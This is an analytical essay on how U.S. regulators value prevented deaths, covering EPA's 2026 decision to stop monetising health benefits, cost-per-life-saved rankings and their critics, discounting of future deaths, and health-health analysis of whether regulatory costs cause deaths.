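In January 2026 EPA stopped giving a dollar value to the deaths and illnesses that its rules prevent by cutting ozone and fine particles (2.5 micrometres across or smaller). It made the change in a rule that limits nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, from new gas turbines. The rule took effect on January 15 (EPA 2026).

The rule was small. In its economic analysis, EPA (2026) estimated that the stricter limits would cost $19.4 million for 2025 to 2032, discounted at 3%. A looser limit for some large, efficient turbines would save their operators between $53.2 million and $106 million, mostly in fuel. EPA reported the change in pollution in tons and did not give it a dollar value. It expected the rule to lower nitrogen oxide emissions by 15 to 296 tons in 2032, but the rule could raise them in earlier years. EPA's yearly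 figures for 2027 to 2032 add up to between 765 tons less and 220 tons more.

EPA cited uncertainty as its reason. In a passage quoted in Hirji's *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, it said its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen so far. It would keep counting emissions "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling to properly monetize those impacts". It also questioned whether analysts should count benefits from cleaning air that already meets national standards, or credit a rule aimed at one pollutant with the gains from reducing another.

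Critics accused EPA of abandoning its mission. The agency's spokeswoman, Brigit Hirsch, answered that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact" (Los Angeles Times, *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution*, 2026). She said EPA still recognised the benefits of reducing both pollutants.

Part of EPA's complaint is fair. Robinson notes that the agency is especially critical of benefit-per-ton estimates, a shortcut used when detailed modelling isn't feasible. In a 2008 rule on stationary engines, for instance, EPA multiplied 77,362 tons of pollution by $2,800 per ton to get about $220 million in benefits, but it didn't say how many deaths it expected to prevent, so readers couldn't tell how reliable the estimate was.

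Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, reject the case for dropping the values altogether. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he has a stake in the matter. They reply that the software already reports ranges as well as single estimates. Costs are uncertain too, yet the turbine analysis discusses that uncertainty in six lines and still gives costs in dollars. They add that a national air standard reflects a judgement about an adequate margin of safety, and that research has not found a level below which fine particles are harmless. On side benefits, they cite the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit of 1974, which Congress passed to save fuel and which also reduced road deaths. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, told Hirji that the agency could express its doubts by publishing a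 range, as it had done before.

Hubbell and Krupnick argue less convincingly that long use and heavy review show the VSL's uncertainties to be acceptable, because reviewers can share a bias for decades. A better test is whether the uncertainty could change the decision. Robinson reports that EPA's central estimates for the stricter 2024 fine-particle standard were about $590 million in costs and more than $22 billion in benefits in 2032. If the true VSL were 80% below the one EPA used, which matches the largest correction for publication bias in wage studies, and nearly all the benefits were avoided deaths, about $4.4 billion in benefits would remain. Even if EPA had also overestimated the number of deaths avoided fivefold, the benefits would still exceed the costs.

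### Standards that never depended on the comparison

EPA did not need these values to set the turbine limits. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to find the best demonstrated system for reducing emissions, taking cost into account, and to base the limit on what that system can achieve. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court held that taking cost into account did not require a quantified cost-benefit analysis. In its 2024 proposal for the turbines, the Biden administration said it had not compared costs with monetised benefits.

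National air quality standards are even less subject to such a test, because the law forbids EPA from considering costs when it sets them, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001. In November 2025, EPA asked an appeals court to strike down the 2024 particle standard, arguing that the previous administration had skipped legally required steps. According to *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026), the court upheld the standard in June 2026.

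The dollar values come from presidential orders on regulatory analysis, and their influence is mostly political. When EPA announced the 2024 standard, it said the rule would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. Officials can more easily weaken a standard if no such figure exists. Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, says in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that people can more easily ignore a benefit without a dollar amount when the costs have one.

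### When a missing value works as a zero

An analyst who values a prevented death at zero is claiming that preventing it is worth nothing. Leaving out the value avoids that claim and lets readers supply their own. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and its only benefit is preventing 20 deaths. Valuing that benefit at zero gives the rule a net loss of $100 million. If the analyst leaves the value out, readers can still calculate that the rule costs $5 million per death prevented and compare that with any VSL.

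Without a forecast of deaths prevented, analysts can still do a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefit must be to equal the cost. At DOT's value, the $100 million rule would have to prevent about seven deaths. Homeland Security's agencies have often used this method because they cannot estimate the chance of a terrorist attack. In 2009 the Transportation Security Administration calculated that screening air cargo, which would cost $276.9 million a year, would break even if it prevented one attack on a typical narrow-body airliner every 2.6 years.

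When officials choose between options by their dollar totals, leaving deaths without a dollar value has the same effect as valuing them at zero. The effect is nearly the same when the analyst does not estimate deaths, because readers then have nothing to multiply by a value of their own. EPA's turbine analysis has this problem. The looser limit saves operators $53.2 million at the low end, which is the value of four or five statistical lives at EPA's old figure. Readers need to know whether the extra pollution would cause more deaths than that over the turbines' lifetimes. Tons of nitrogen oxides can't be converted into deaths without estimating who breathes the resulting pollution and how it affects them.

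### The practice spreads

EPA called the change temporary, but by the summer it had applied the change well beyond turbines. An August 2026 opinion piece in Mother Jones lists rules in which EPA left out health benefits, covering vehicles, coal and oil power plants, wood products and emissions tests for heavy-duty vehicles. It says EPA had also stopped valuing reductions in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and greenhouse gases, and no longer estimated how many lives its rules would save. If so, EPA has removed the figures readers would need to apply their own value of a statistical life, even though it says it still considers health.

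The sums are largest in the repeal of climate rules. *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones 2026) reports that EPA claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion when it ended greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February, and roughly $310 billion when it repealed key limits for power plants in September. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the standards for power plants and light-duty vehicles would cause about $780 billion in losses from extra air pollution, on top of the forgone climate benefits. That is nearly half of EPA's combined claimed savings, though the comparison is rough because EPA's total also covers heavier vehicles.

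## Tables of cost per life saved, and their critics

An analyst can calculate a rule's cost per life saved without choosing a VSL, by dividing the rule's cost by the number of deaths it is forecast to prevent. Since the 1980s, American economists have used this calculation to rank rules that protect people from very different hazards. Much of the evidence that regulation is inconsistent comes from a few of these rankings. Critics have shown that the most quoted figures are unreliable. Large differences between rules remain after corrections, but they are far smaller than the most quoted ones.

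### How analysts build a table

The first step is to calculate the rule's net cost. OMB's *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, a chapter of the federal budget for 2003, recommends counting costs to everyone, including firms and state governments, and subtracting any savings, such as lower energy use. OMB also subtracts the value of any other benefits that the agency has priced, such as fewer injuries. If the savings and other benefits exceed the costs, the net cost is negative, even without putting a value on the lives saved.

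The second step is to estimate the number of deaths the rule will prevent. For accidents, analysts can usually take the risk from records of past deaths. For chemicals that cause cancer, they often have to extrapolate from animal experiments, and two competent analysts can reach very different numbers. In either case, the agency is making a forecast, usually before the rule takes effect.

The third step is discounting, which gives a death less weight the later it would have occurred. With a discount rate r, a death prevented t years from now counts as 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of a death prevented today, so:

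cost per life saved = discounted net cost ÷ discounted number of deaths prevented

Suppose a rule costs $10 million today and prevents exactly one death. Its cost per life saved depends on the rate and the delay:

| Discount rate | Death prevented now | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 3% | $10 million | $18 million | $24 million |
| 7% | $10 million | $39 million | $76 million |
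| 10% | $10 million | $67 million | $174 million |

At a 10% discount rate, a death 20 years away counts as about 0.15 of a death, and one 30 years away as less than 0.06. Cancer often appears decades after exposure, while a car crash kills at once. A high discount rate therefore makes the cost per life saved look many times higher for cancer rules but hardly changes it for crash rules.

### Morrall's 44 rules

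John Morrall compiled the best-known table of cost per life saved while he was an economist at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office within OMB that reviews major rules. *A Review of the Record* (Morrall 1986) covers 44 rules that agencies had issued, proposed or rejected, which were all he could find with reasonably complete data. He discounted costs and deaths at 10%, and counted preventing 50 hospital stays or two permanent disabilities as preventing one death. The examples below come from his table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, and are in 1984 dollars.

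| Rule | Agency and year | Status | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns | DOT, 1967 | Issued | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Chloroform and similar chemicals in drinking water | EPA, 1979 | Issued | 322 | $300,000 |
| Asbestos at work | OSHA, 1972 | Issued | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Arsenic at work | OSHA, 1978 | Issued | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
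| DES, a synthetic hormone, in cattle feed | Food and Drug Administration, 1979 | Issued | 68 | $132 million |
| Arsenic from low-arsenic copper smelters | EPA, 1986 | Rejected | 0.09 | $764 million |
| Formaldehyde at work | OSHA, 1985 | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

The median cost was $500,000 per life saved for the 17 safety rules that agencies had issued or proposed, and $37.6 million for the 19 cancer rules. Morrall calculated that, at those costs, $1 billion would save 2,000 lives through safety rules or 27 through cancer rules, assuming that similar opportunities were still available. The pattern also held within OSHA, which regulates both kinds of hazard. Its most expensive safety rule cost less per life saved than its cheapest cancer rule.

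These are average costs, which can hide waste within a rule. Morrall gives the example of a proposed rule on grain dust, which can explode. The rule's average cost was $2.8 million per life saved, but most of the lives saved were at large export elevators, while most of the costs fell on small country ones. A rule for the large elevators alone would have had a much lower cost per life saved.

### Later tables

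OMB published a table with the federal budget in 1992 that lists 50 rules, based on analyses from the 1970s and 1980s. Their costs range from several hundred thousand dollars to billions of dollars per life saved. A chapter in the 2003 budget lists ten rules from 1995 to 2000 and gives their cost per life-year, or expected year of life saved. Two of the ten saved more money than they cost. Padding car interiors to protect people's heads cost about $50,000 per life-year, and limiting workers' exposure to the solvent methylene chloride cost $1.16 million.

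For a rule in the 2003 list on by-products of disinfecting drinking water, the cost per life-year saved ranged from less than zero to infinity. The upper figure is infinite because the agency's lowest forecast was that the rule would save no life-years. Its highest was 5,130 a year. The uncertainty about this rule was greater than the differences among most of the others. Morrall's table hides such uncertainty because it gives only one figure for each rule.

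The largest collection came from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) compiles published estimates for 587 measures, including medical treatments and advice from doctors as well as regulations. The median cost per life-year saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

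The Harvard medians fit Morrall's quite well. Tammy Tengs, who led the project, estimated that preventing an early death saves 10 to 20 discounted years of life. Multiplying the medians by those numbers gives roughly $0.5 million to $1 million per life saved for injury prevention and $28 million to $56 million for toxin control. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because both tables use heavy discounting of future deaths and include some of the same EPA rules.

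### Rules that never took effect and risks that Morrall revised

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling was the most persistent critic of these tables. In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), she points out that many of the rules at the bottom of Morrall's list never took effect. Agencies rejected several because the benefits did not justify the costs, so critics of regulation were citing cases in which agencies had done what the critics wanted. Morrall's figures support her. Thirteen of the rules on his list cost more than $100 million per life saved, and agencies had issued only one of them, the ban on DES in cattle feed. The eight rejected rules had a median cost of $289 million per life saved, compared with about $2 million for the 26 issued rules.

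Removing the rejected and proposed rules reduces the highest cost per life saved from $72 billion to $132 million. The $72 billion figure comes from a proposed formaldehyde rule that Morrall expected to prevent one death in a hundred years.

Heinzerling also objects that Morrall replaced some agencies' risk estimates with lower ones. Morrall had been open about this. In 12 cases he used published studies in place of the agency's risk estimate. Where an agency had relied on the top of a range, he used a figure from the middle or the one he thought most reliable. He also often cut the assumed effectiveness of safety rules from 100% to about 50%. He generally left the agencies' cost estimates alone, partly because firms often find cheaper ways to comply than expected.

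Morrall had a good reason to adjust the risks, because a ranking that combines worst-case estimates for chemicals with average estimates for car crashes makes chemical rules look better than they are. Heinzerling replies that the choice between a high and a middle estimate is a question of values, since it depends on how cautious society should be when the science is unsettled. That may be a reason to regulate strictly, but a table meant to compare expected deaths should use the expected number for every hazard. A better objection is that outsiders could not check Morrall's work. The law professor Richard Parker, writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, complained that Morrall had still not named the studies behind his revisions, almost all of which raised the cost per life saved.

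Heinzerling also objects that the tables leave out benefits. Morrall counted non-fatal illness where he had figures for it, but toxic chemicals can also damage nerves, fertility and wildlife in ways that agencies rarely quantify. In practice, she says, the only benefit the table includes for most chemical rules is the prevention of fatal cancers. Parker found a more extreme version of the problem in a later scorecard by the economist Robert Hahn, who claimed that more than half of major rules failed a cost-benefit test. Hahn had counted benefits without a dollar value as zero, as EPA has in its recent analyses. This gave 41 of his 136 rules a benefit of zero, including one to protect 3.9 million farm workers from acute pesticide poisoning.

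### Whether a later death should count for less

Discounting changes Morrall's table more than the omitted benefits do, at least where anyone has measured the effect. Heinzerling calculates that discounting cut the OSHA arsenic rule's benefit from 11.7 lives a year to about 0.35. At a 10% discount rate, a reduction of that size corresponds to an average delay of about 37 years. Without discounting, the rule's cost per life saved falls from $92.5 million to about $2.8 million. The table lists the undiscounted 11.7 lives next to the discounted $92.5 million, so multiplying the two overstates the rule's yearly cost by a factor of about 33.

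When Heinzerling used the agencies' own risk estimates and did not discount deaths, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life saved. Studies at the time commonly put the VSL between $3 million and $7 million, so nearly every rule became defensible.

*Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (1999), by the legal scholar John Donohue, separates the effects of these corrections. Morrall had treated 22 of the 44 rules as costing too much for the lives they save. Heinzerling's points about the selection of rules, the revised estimates and the withdrawn proposals reduce that number to 11, and her refusal to discount reduces it to two. Donohue agrees that a 10% discount rate is too high, but thinks a rate of zero exaggerates the case for regulation as much as Morrall exaggerated the case against it.

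The usual argument for discounting lives is that discounting only money would justify delaying life-saving programmes forever. Suppose a programme can save a life for $1 million this year or in any later year, and that money earns 5% a year. Waiting a year turns $1 million into $1.05 million, which saves 1.05 lives. If later lives count in full, waiting is better, and it will be better again next year, so the programme never starts. Economists call this the Keeler–Cretin paradox. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) answers that the cost of saving a life may rise, and that people can't put off most environmental protection. A worker who breathes arsenic today may die of it in 2060, and spending money in 2059 won't undo the exposure.

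She is right that the paradox doesn't describe this choice, but there is a simpler argument for some discounting, based on what the VSL measures. In *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, Sunstein and Rowell (2007) argue that analysts discount the money people would spend to reduce a risk, not the lives themselves. If a worker would pay less today to avoid a fatal cancer in 30 years than to avoid a fatal accident this year, a value based on accidents is too high for the cancer.

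How much less the worker would pay to remove a later risk depends on the discount rate. Suppose she would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year. At a 10% rate, she would pay under $6 to remove the same risk of dying 30 years from now, and at 3% she would pay about $41. The $6 figure is hard to believe of anyone who saves for retirement or gives up smoking. The arsenic rule would cost about $8 million per life saved at 3% and about $33 million at 7%. Government practice offers little guidance on which rate to choose because agencies have used different rates for different hazards, which Sunstein and Rowell call erratic.

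This reasoning applies only when the same person pays now and benefits later. Heinzerling points out that at a 5% discount rate, the deaths of a billion people 500 years from now count for less than one death today. None of those people can tell us what they would pay. In *Discounting life*, her reply to Donohue, she says the weight given to future deaths depends on moral commitments, not financial rates of return. Even Sunstein and Rowell agree that, for distant generations, discounting can raise serious problems of fairness, which they think need a separate analysis. Most of the disputed rules in Morrall's table concern cancers in people who are already alive, so a low positive rate seems reasonable for those rules.

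### The 60,000 lives

In 1996 Tengs and John Graham, the director of the Harvard center, used their collection to estimate that the United States could save about 60,200 more lives a year by spending the same money on different measures. Graham, who later became head of OIRA, called the loss of these lives "statistical murder". The estimate became one of the most quoted numbers in the debate over regulation.

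Tengs explained the method in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA). The researchers had national figures on costs and benefits for 185 of their 587 measures. They asked experts what share of the target population each measure reached, and multiplied its full cost and full benefit by that share. For instance, screening every black newborn for sickle cell disease would cost about $227,000 a year, and 80% were already being screened, so current spending was about $182,000. Across all 185 measures, spending totaled $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 life-years.

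The study then calculated what the same $21.4 billion could have achieved if it had gone first to the measures with the lowest cost per life-year, until the money ran out. This would have saved 1,230,000 life-years, 638,000 more than the original allocation. Spread over the 60,200 additional lives saved, the gain is about 10.6 life-years per life. That figure is low because the study discounted future years at 5%. At that rate, saving a 35-year-old who would live another 42 years counts as saving about 17 years.

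The calculation assumes that the $21.4 billion was real spending, but Heinzerling shows that some of it was never spent. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental controls that EPA might have adopted, and EPA had put only 11 of them into effect. Tengs said the study assumed that just 20 of the 185 measures had not been implemented at all. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 controls as at least partly in place even though no agency had required them. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some firms might have adopted such controls anyway. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would voluntarily adopt controls as expensive as the study said these were. The study also listed some measures more than once, using different analysts' estimates, including controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which appeared five times.

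These errors probably do not account for most of the 60,000. When Tengs repeated the analysis for 139 government regulations alone, they cost $4.11 billion a year. If those regulations are all among the 185 measures, spending on them that never happened accounts for at most about a fifth of the money the study reallocated.

The more serious mistake was to blame regulators for the result. In the exercise with regulations alone, the best use of the $4.11 billion would have saved 117,000 more life-years, or about 11,000 lives at 10.6 years each. Heinzerling found that over half of the potential gain in the full study came from medicine, and that reallocating resources within EPA would have produced less than 2% of it, or at most about 1,200 lives. Yet Graham cited the 60,000 lives in Senate testimony as evidence that federal agencies needed reform. Tengs rejected that reading in her reply to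 Heinzerling, saying that the papers were not an analysis of the regulatory system.

Parker adds that two of the 185 measures accounted for two-thirds of the 60,000 lives, and nine for 95%, which he takes as a sign of a few neglected opportunities rather than widespread irrationality. He also rejects the idea that money spent on a small risk takes money away from a larger one. The United States then spent $36 billion a year on lottery tickets, he argues, so it could pay for more medical care without canceling a chemical rule. He is right that no official controlled the $21.4 billion as a single budget, but the loss of about 40,000 lives that two measures could have saved would still be very large, whether or not preventing it meant giving up a regulation.

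### How much variation is left

Morrall answered his critics in *Saving Lives* (2003), which covers a longer list of 76 rules that the federal government issued between 1967 and 2001. He says that most of the specific criticism was based on misrepresentations and mistakes. He again finds wide differences in cost per life saved, with safety rules and rules against heart disease costing less than rules against cancer. He also suggests several possible rules that would save lives more cheaply than the vast majority of those already issued.

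In his first table, the most expensive of the 44 rules cost 720,000 times as much per life saved as the cheapest. Among the 26 issued rules, the ratio was about 1,300. The OSHA arsenic rule cost 925 times as much per life saved as collapsible steering columns at a 10% discount rate. A rough correction lowers that to about 80 times at 3% and 28 times with no discounting, if the steering column figure stays the same. In OMB's list of ten later rules, the methylene chloride limit cost about 23 times as much per life-year as padded car interiors.

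Discounting cannot explain the largest gaps between accident rules. The automatic train controls that Congress had ordered cost about $120 million for each death prevented or its equivalent in other benefits, using DOT's 2009 VSL of $6 million to convert those benefits. That is roughly a thousand times the figure for the same department's truck brake rule. Whether gaps of this size are unreasonable depends on what else differs between the hazards.

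The claim that health rules cost far more than safety rules is less well supported. It is true mainly of rules aimed at rare cancers among small groups of workers or nearby residents. The 1979 drinking water rule addressed a cancer risk but was one of the cheapest in Morrall's table. EPA's 2024 standard for fine particles is another exception, with agency estimates that imply a cost as low as $130,000 per life saved, close to the figure for truck brakes.

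In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) applied a different benchmark to nine more recent EPA air rules. They asked whether each rule cost so much per life saved that paying for it would cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

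## When the cost of a rule causes deaths of its own

The nine air rules all passed. Their average costs ran from $200,000 to $24 million per life saved, and Broughel and Viscusi estimate that a rule has to cost about $100 million per life saved before it kills more people than it protects. Economists call that figure the cost-per-life-saved cut-off. They call the comparison health-health analysis, because it sets deaths against deaths. The argument has four steps:

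1. A safety rule uses up money.
2. Someone pays, through lower wages, higher prices or smaller profits, and has less left to spend.
3. People with less to spend are more likely to die, because they put off seeing a doctor, keep an old car or live somewhere more dangerous.
4. A rule that costs enough per life saved therefore causes more deaths than it prevents.

As a formula:

net deaths prevented = deaths prevented − (cost of the rule ÷ cut-off)

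Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and prevents five deaths. If every $100 million of lost income causes one death, paying for the rule causes ten deaths, so five more people die than without the rule.

Health-health analysis covers only the deaths caused by a rule's cost. It leaves out deaths that rules can cause more directly, for instance when fuel economy standards lead to smaller, less crashworthy cars or when a rule delays a useful technology.

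### Estimating the cut-off from incomes and death rates

The decision scientist Ralph Keeney published the first formal model in 1990. He used death rates at different incomes to calculate how many more people would die if the cost of a rule made them poorer. He estimated one death for every $3.1 million to $7.25 million in costs, in 1980 dollars, depending on who paid. In 1994, Randall Lutter and John Morrall, who compiled the table of 44 rules, estimated a cut-off of $9 million to $12 million, based partly on a comparison of incomes and death rates across countries.

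Broughel and Viscusi think these figures are implausibly low. Keeney's upper figure comes to $18.8 million in 2015 dollars, only twice the VSL they use. For that figure to be right, people who buy safety at the rate the VSL implies would have to spend half of every extra dollar on reducing their risk of death.

### Viscusi's formula

Viscusi (1994), in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria*, found a way to calculate the cut-off without comparing incomes and death rates at all:

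cut-off = VSL ÷ share of extra income spent on reducing risk

With a VSL of $10 million and a share of 10%, the cut-off is $100 million. Suppose a rule costs a million people $100 each, or $100 million in total. Each of them spends $10 less on safety, which adds up to $10 million. People with a VSL of $10 million buy safety until preventing one more expected death would cost them $10 million, so cutting their safety spending by that amount leads to one more expected death.

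The share is hard to observe, so Broughel and Viscusi use health spending as a stand-in. Households and their employers spend 10.9% of income on health, and total national health spending is 17.8% of income. They assume health spending rises by 0.7% when income rises by 1%, so people spend between 7.6 and 12.5 cents of an extra dollar on health. Dividing a VSL of $9.4 million by those shares gives $75.4 million to $123.2 million. Broughel and Viscusi later raised the range to $83.1 million–$133.8 million for 2019 in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021).

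| Estimate | Year | Method | Cut-off in 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeney | 1990 | Incomes and death rates | $8.1 million to $18.8 million |
| Lutter and Morrall | 1994 | Formula plus cross-country data | $14.7 million to $19.7 million |
| Viscusi | 1994 | Formula | $84.5 million |
| Lutter and Morrall (1999), in *The Cost-Per-Saved Cutoff for Safety-Enhancing Regulations*, with Viscusi | 1999 | Formula plus risky habits | $25.4 million |
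| Broughel and Viscusi | 2017 | Formula | $75.4 million to $123.2 million |

Viscusi was an author of three of these estimates, and the one from 1999 is less than a third of either of the others. In 1999, he and his co-authors kept the 10% share but added smoking, heavy drinking and other habits that shorten lives, using estimates of how each changes with income. The cut-off fell from $50 million to $15 million in 1990 dollars. If nothing else in the model changed, about 70% of the deaths in the 1999 estimate came from these habits.

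Broughel and Viscusi dropped the habits again in 2017 because the evidence on them had become confusing. Poor people smoke more, but Kenkel and colleagues (2014) found that Americans who received more money through a tax credit also smoked more. A loss of income might therefore prevent some deaths from smoking. Dropping the habits accounts for most of the gap between $25 million and $99 million, the midpoint of the 2017 range.

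### The judge and the letter

The idea reached the courts in 1991, in *UAW v. OSHA*. Unions and manufacturers had challenged an OSHA rule that required employers to lock machinery off during repairs. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 122 deaths a year. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the rule back for a better explanation and held that OSHA could read the law on safety standards as calling for cost-benefit analysis. The union assumed that rules based on cost-benefit analysis would protect workers less than rules limited only by what industry could manage.

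Judge Stephen Williams disputed that assumption in a concurrence, reproduced on OpenJurist. He said that regulation reduces incomes, that "larger incomes enable people to lead safer lives", and that squeamishness about valuing life could therefore be deadly. He gave Keeney's estimate as one death per $7.5 million and also cited a 1982 study in which 1% more income was associated with about 0.05% lower mortality. Americans then had a total income of roughly $5 trillion, and about 2.2 million of them died each year, so the study implies about one death per $45 million, several times Keeney's figure. Williams acknowledged that healthier people may simply earn more.

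OMB was less cautious. In March 1992 James MacRae, the acting head of OIRA, suspended review of an OSHA proposal to limit air contaminants in construction, shipping and farming. OSHA expected the limits to cost up to $163 million a year and to prevent 8 to 13 deaths. MacRae divided $163 million by $7.5 million, the cost assumed to cause one death, and told OSHA that the rule would cause about 22 deaths. Two OMB analysts had to explain this to Congress, and a Senate committee chairman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to investigate.

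GAO's *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992) harshly criticizes OMB's exercise. Keeney told the auditors that he agreed with its spirit but that OMB had not applied his model properly. His calculations were illustrations based on 1960 death rates. GAO also concluded that OMB was really doing cost-benefit analysis, which the courts had indicated OSHA could not use for toxic substances. OMB answered that it had only "raised questions".

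OMB also failed to adjust for inflation when it divided a 1992 cost by Keeney's figure, which was in 1980 dollars. The adjusted figure would have been between $11 million and $12 million, and the estimate would have dropped from 22 deaths to about 14, barely above the top of OSHA's range. With the $50 million figure that Viscusi published two years later, the estimate would have been about three deaths, and the rule would have passed easily.

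One of GAO's objections was that the rule would cost a construction worker at most $29 a year by its calculation, and that so small a loss was highly unlikely to seriously affect anyone's health. This objection is weak because the rule's benefit to each worker was also tiny, and an analyst who adds up the small gains has to add up the small losses too. Preventing 7 to 11 deaths among 5 million construction workers lowers each one's risk of death by about 2 in a million, while losing $29 raises it by about 0.6 in a million at a cut-off of $50 million.

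### Whether lower income causes the deaths

Poor people die younger partly because illness makes people poor. Someone with a bad heart works less, earns less and dies early, and a higher wage might not have helped. Schooling can also raise both income and health. When V. Kerry Smith and colleagues (1994) added more controls to Lutter and Morrall's cross-country data, the effect of income fell to a tenth of its size and was no longer statistically significant. An effect that small would raise the cut-off roughly tenfold.

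Researchers have studied mortality among people whose income changed by luck. Deaths fell by 2% in American counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winning reduced the chance of dying, but a later, separate one found no effect on adult mortality. Americans who received larger Social Security pensions because of a quirk in the law died at higher rates than those who received smaller ones. Broughel and Viscusi reply that income probably matters most in childhood, with effects that take decades to appear, so short studies of adults would miss them. Their explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the size of the effect is very hard to check.

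Viscusi's formula avoids the problem of reverse causation by assuming, rather than measuring, how much safety spending reduces deaths. Its cut-off is right only if people's last dollars of safety spending reduce deaths at the rate the VSL implies. Kim and Ruhm (2012) found that Americans who inherited money spent more on health care but did not live significantly longer. The true cut-off is higher than the formula gives if extra health care does little good, but lower if people also buy safety through better food, housing and cars. Broughel and Viscusi emphasise the second possibility and say "with significant confidence" that any rule costing more than $123.2 million per life saved does net harm, but the evidence doesn't support that much confidence.

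Broughel and Baxter (2021) are more careful in *Mortality Risk Analysis for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Occupational Exposure*. They accept that either method's estimate could be too high or too low, and average $38.6 million, a newer estimate from income and mortality data, with the formula's $108.5 million.

### Who pays, and whether the money is gone

A loss of $1,000 is more dangerous to a cleaner than to a surgeon. Chapman and Hariharan (1996) estimated that the total cost expected to cause one death is about twice as high for the richest fifth of Americans as for the poorest fifth. A rule that raises the price of bread may therefore cause twice as many deaths as one that costs shareholders the same amount. Few analysts know who ultimately pays for a rule, since firms can pass costs on to customers, workers or owners.

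The people who pay for a rule may also be different from the people it protects. Kuchler and colleagues (1999) estimated that a ban on harvesting oysters in the Gulf of Mexico would prevent about 17 deaths a year from food poisoning but cause 8 to 12 by reducing fishermen's income. They calculated the deaths caused by the ban using Keeney's revised cut-off of 1997. Viscusi's formula gives only one to three.

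The number of deaths caused by a rule's cost also depends on whether the rule destroys income or moves it. When a builder buys exhaust hoods, the hood maker's workers get paid, and they can afford doctors too. The usual reply is that those workers would otherwise have made something else that people wanted, so the country is poorer by whatever they would have made. This reply is right when most people have jobs and less so in a slump. It also doesn't apply to payments that use up no labour or materials. If a rule shuts out competitors and lets a firm raise its prices, customers lose what the owners gain, and the net effect on deaths depends on which group is poorer.

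Rules can also leave people with more income. OSHA expected its air limits to prevent 12,000 illnesses a year that kept people off work, and OMB's calculation left out the wages those workers would have kept and the medical bills they would have avoided.

Broughel and Baxter go furthest in the other direction, by treating much of a rule's cost as lost investment that would have grown for ever. They studied OSHA's 2021 emergency rule on COVID-19 in health care, which the agency expected to cost about $4 billion and prevent 776 deaths. In their model the rule saves 735 lives on balance at first, but it starts to do net harm after 69 years, and after a century it has caused 2,134 more deaths than it prevented. They assume that the lost investment grows by 5.6% a year and the cut-off by only 1.25%, and they do not discount future deaths. Under those assumptions any rule with a positive net cost,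 like any private spending of money that could have been invested, must eventually cause more deaths than it prevents, however many lives it saves now.

### What the test adds to cost-benefit analysis

Health-health analysis adds very little where an agency is allowed to weigh costs against benefits. People spend only part of their extra income on safety, so the cut-off in Viscusi's formula is always higher than the VSL. If the VSL is $10 million and the cut-off is $100 million, a rule that fails the mortality test costs at least ten times the VSL per life saved, so it already fails a cost-benefit test. Two of the nine air rules, on small boilers and certain engines, cost $24 million and $19 million per life saved. Both pass the mortality test easily, even though each costs about twice the VSL or more.

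Broughel and Viscusi also suggest adding the deaths from lost income to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would count some costs twice. In their example, a rule costs $754 million and causes ten deaths. But the $754 million already covers everything people would have bought with the money, including about $94 million worth of safety, the value of ten statistical lives at $9.4 million each.

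The test is more useful where the law forbids cost-benefit analysis, as it does for national air quality standards. An agency that must put health first has good reason to avoid a rule that causes more deaths than it prevents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1996 that courts should treat such a decision as arbitrary. GAO would presumably still object that the calculation starts from the rule's cost, but the result is a number of deaths, which people can care about without accepting a price for a life.

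### How many rules fail

The midpoint of Broughel and Viscusi's range is about $45 million in the 1984 dollars that Morrall used. Seventeen of his 44 rules cost more than that per life saved, but agencies had rejected eight of them and only proposed another four. The other five are among the 26 rules that agencies issued, and they cover uranium mill waste, coke ovens, asbestos and arsenic at work, and DES in cattle feed. Twenty-three rules exceed the 1999 cut-off, including ten that agencies issued.

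All the rules that fail target causes of cancer, and Morrall had discounted the deaths they prevent at 10% a year. That is a poor basis for comparing them with deaths from lost income, especially if those also come decades later. Without discounting, the arsenic rule passes even at Keeney's lowest cut-off, and on Heinzerling's corrected figures hardly any of the 44 rules would fail.

Hahn, Lutter and Viscusi (2000) examined 24 federal rules and estimated that more than half increased mortality, although the 24 together reduced it. Broughel and Viscusi warn that the nine air rules could still cause harm, because the experts' views imply at least a 5% chance that each rule saves nobody. That uncertainty is a reason to study fine particles further, but a small chance of no benefit doesn't make a rule dangerous if its average result is good.

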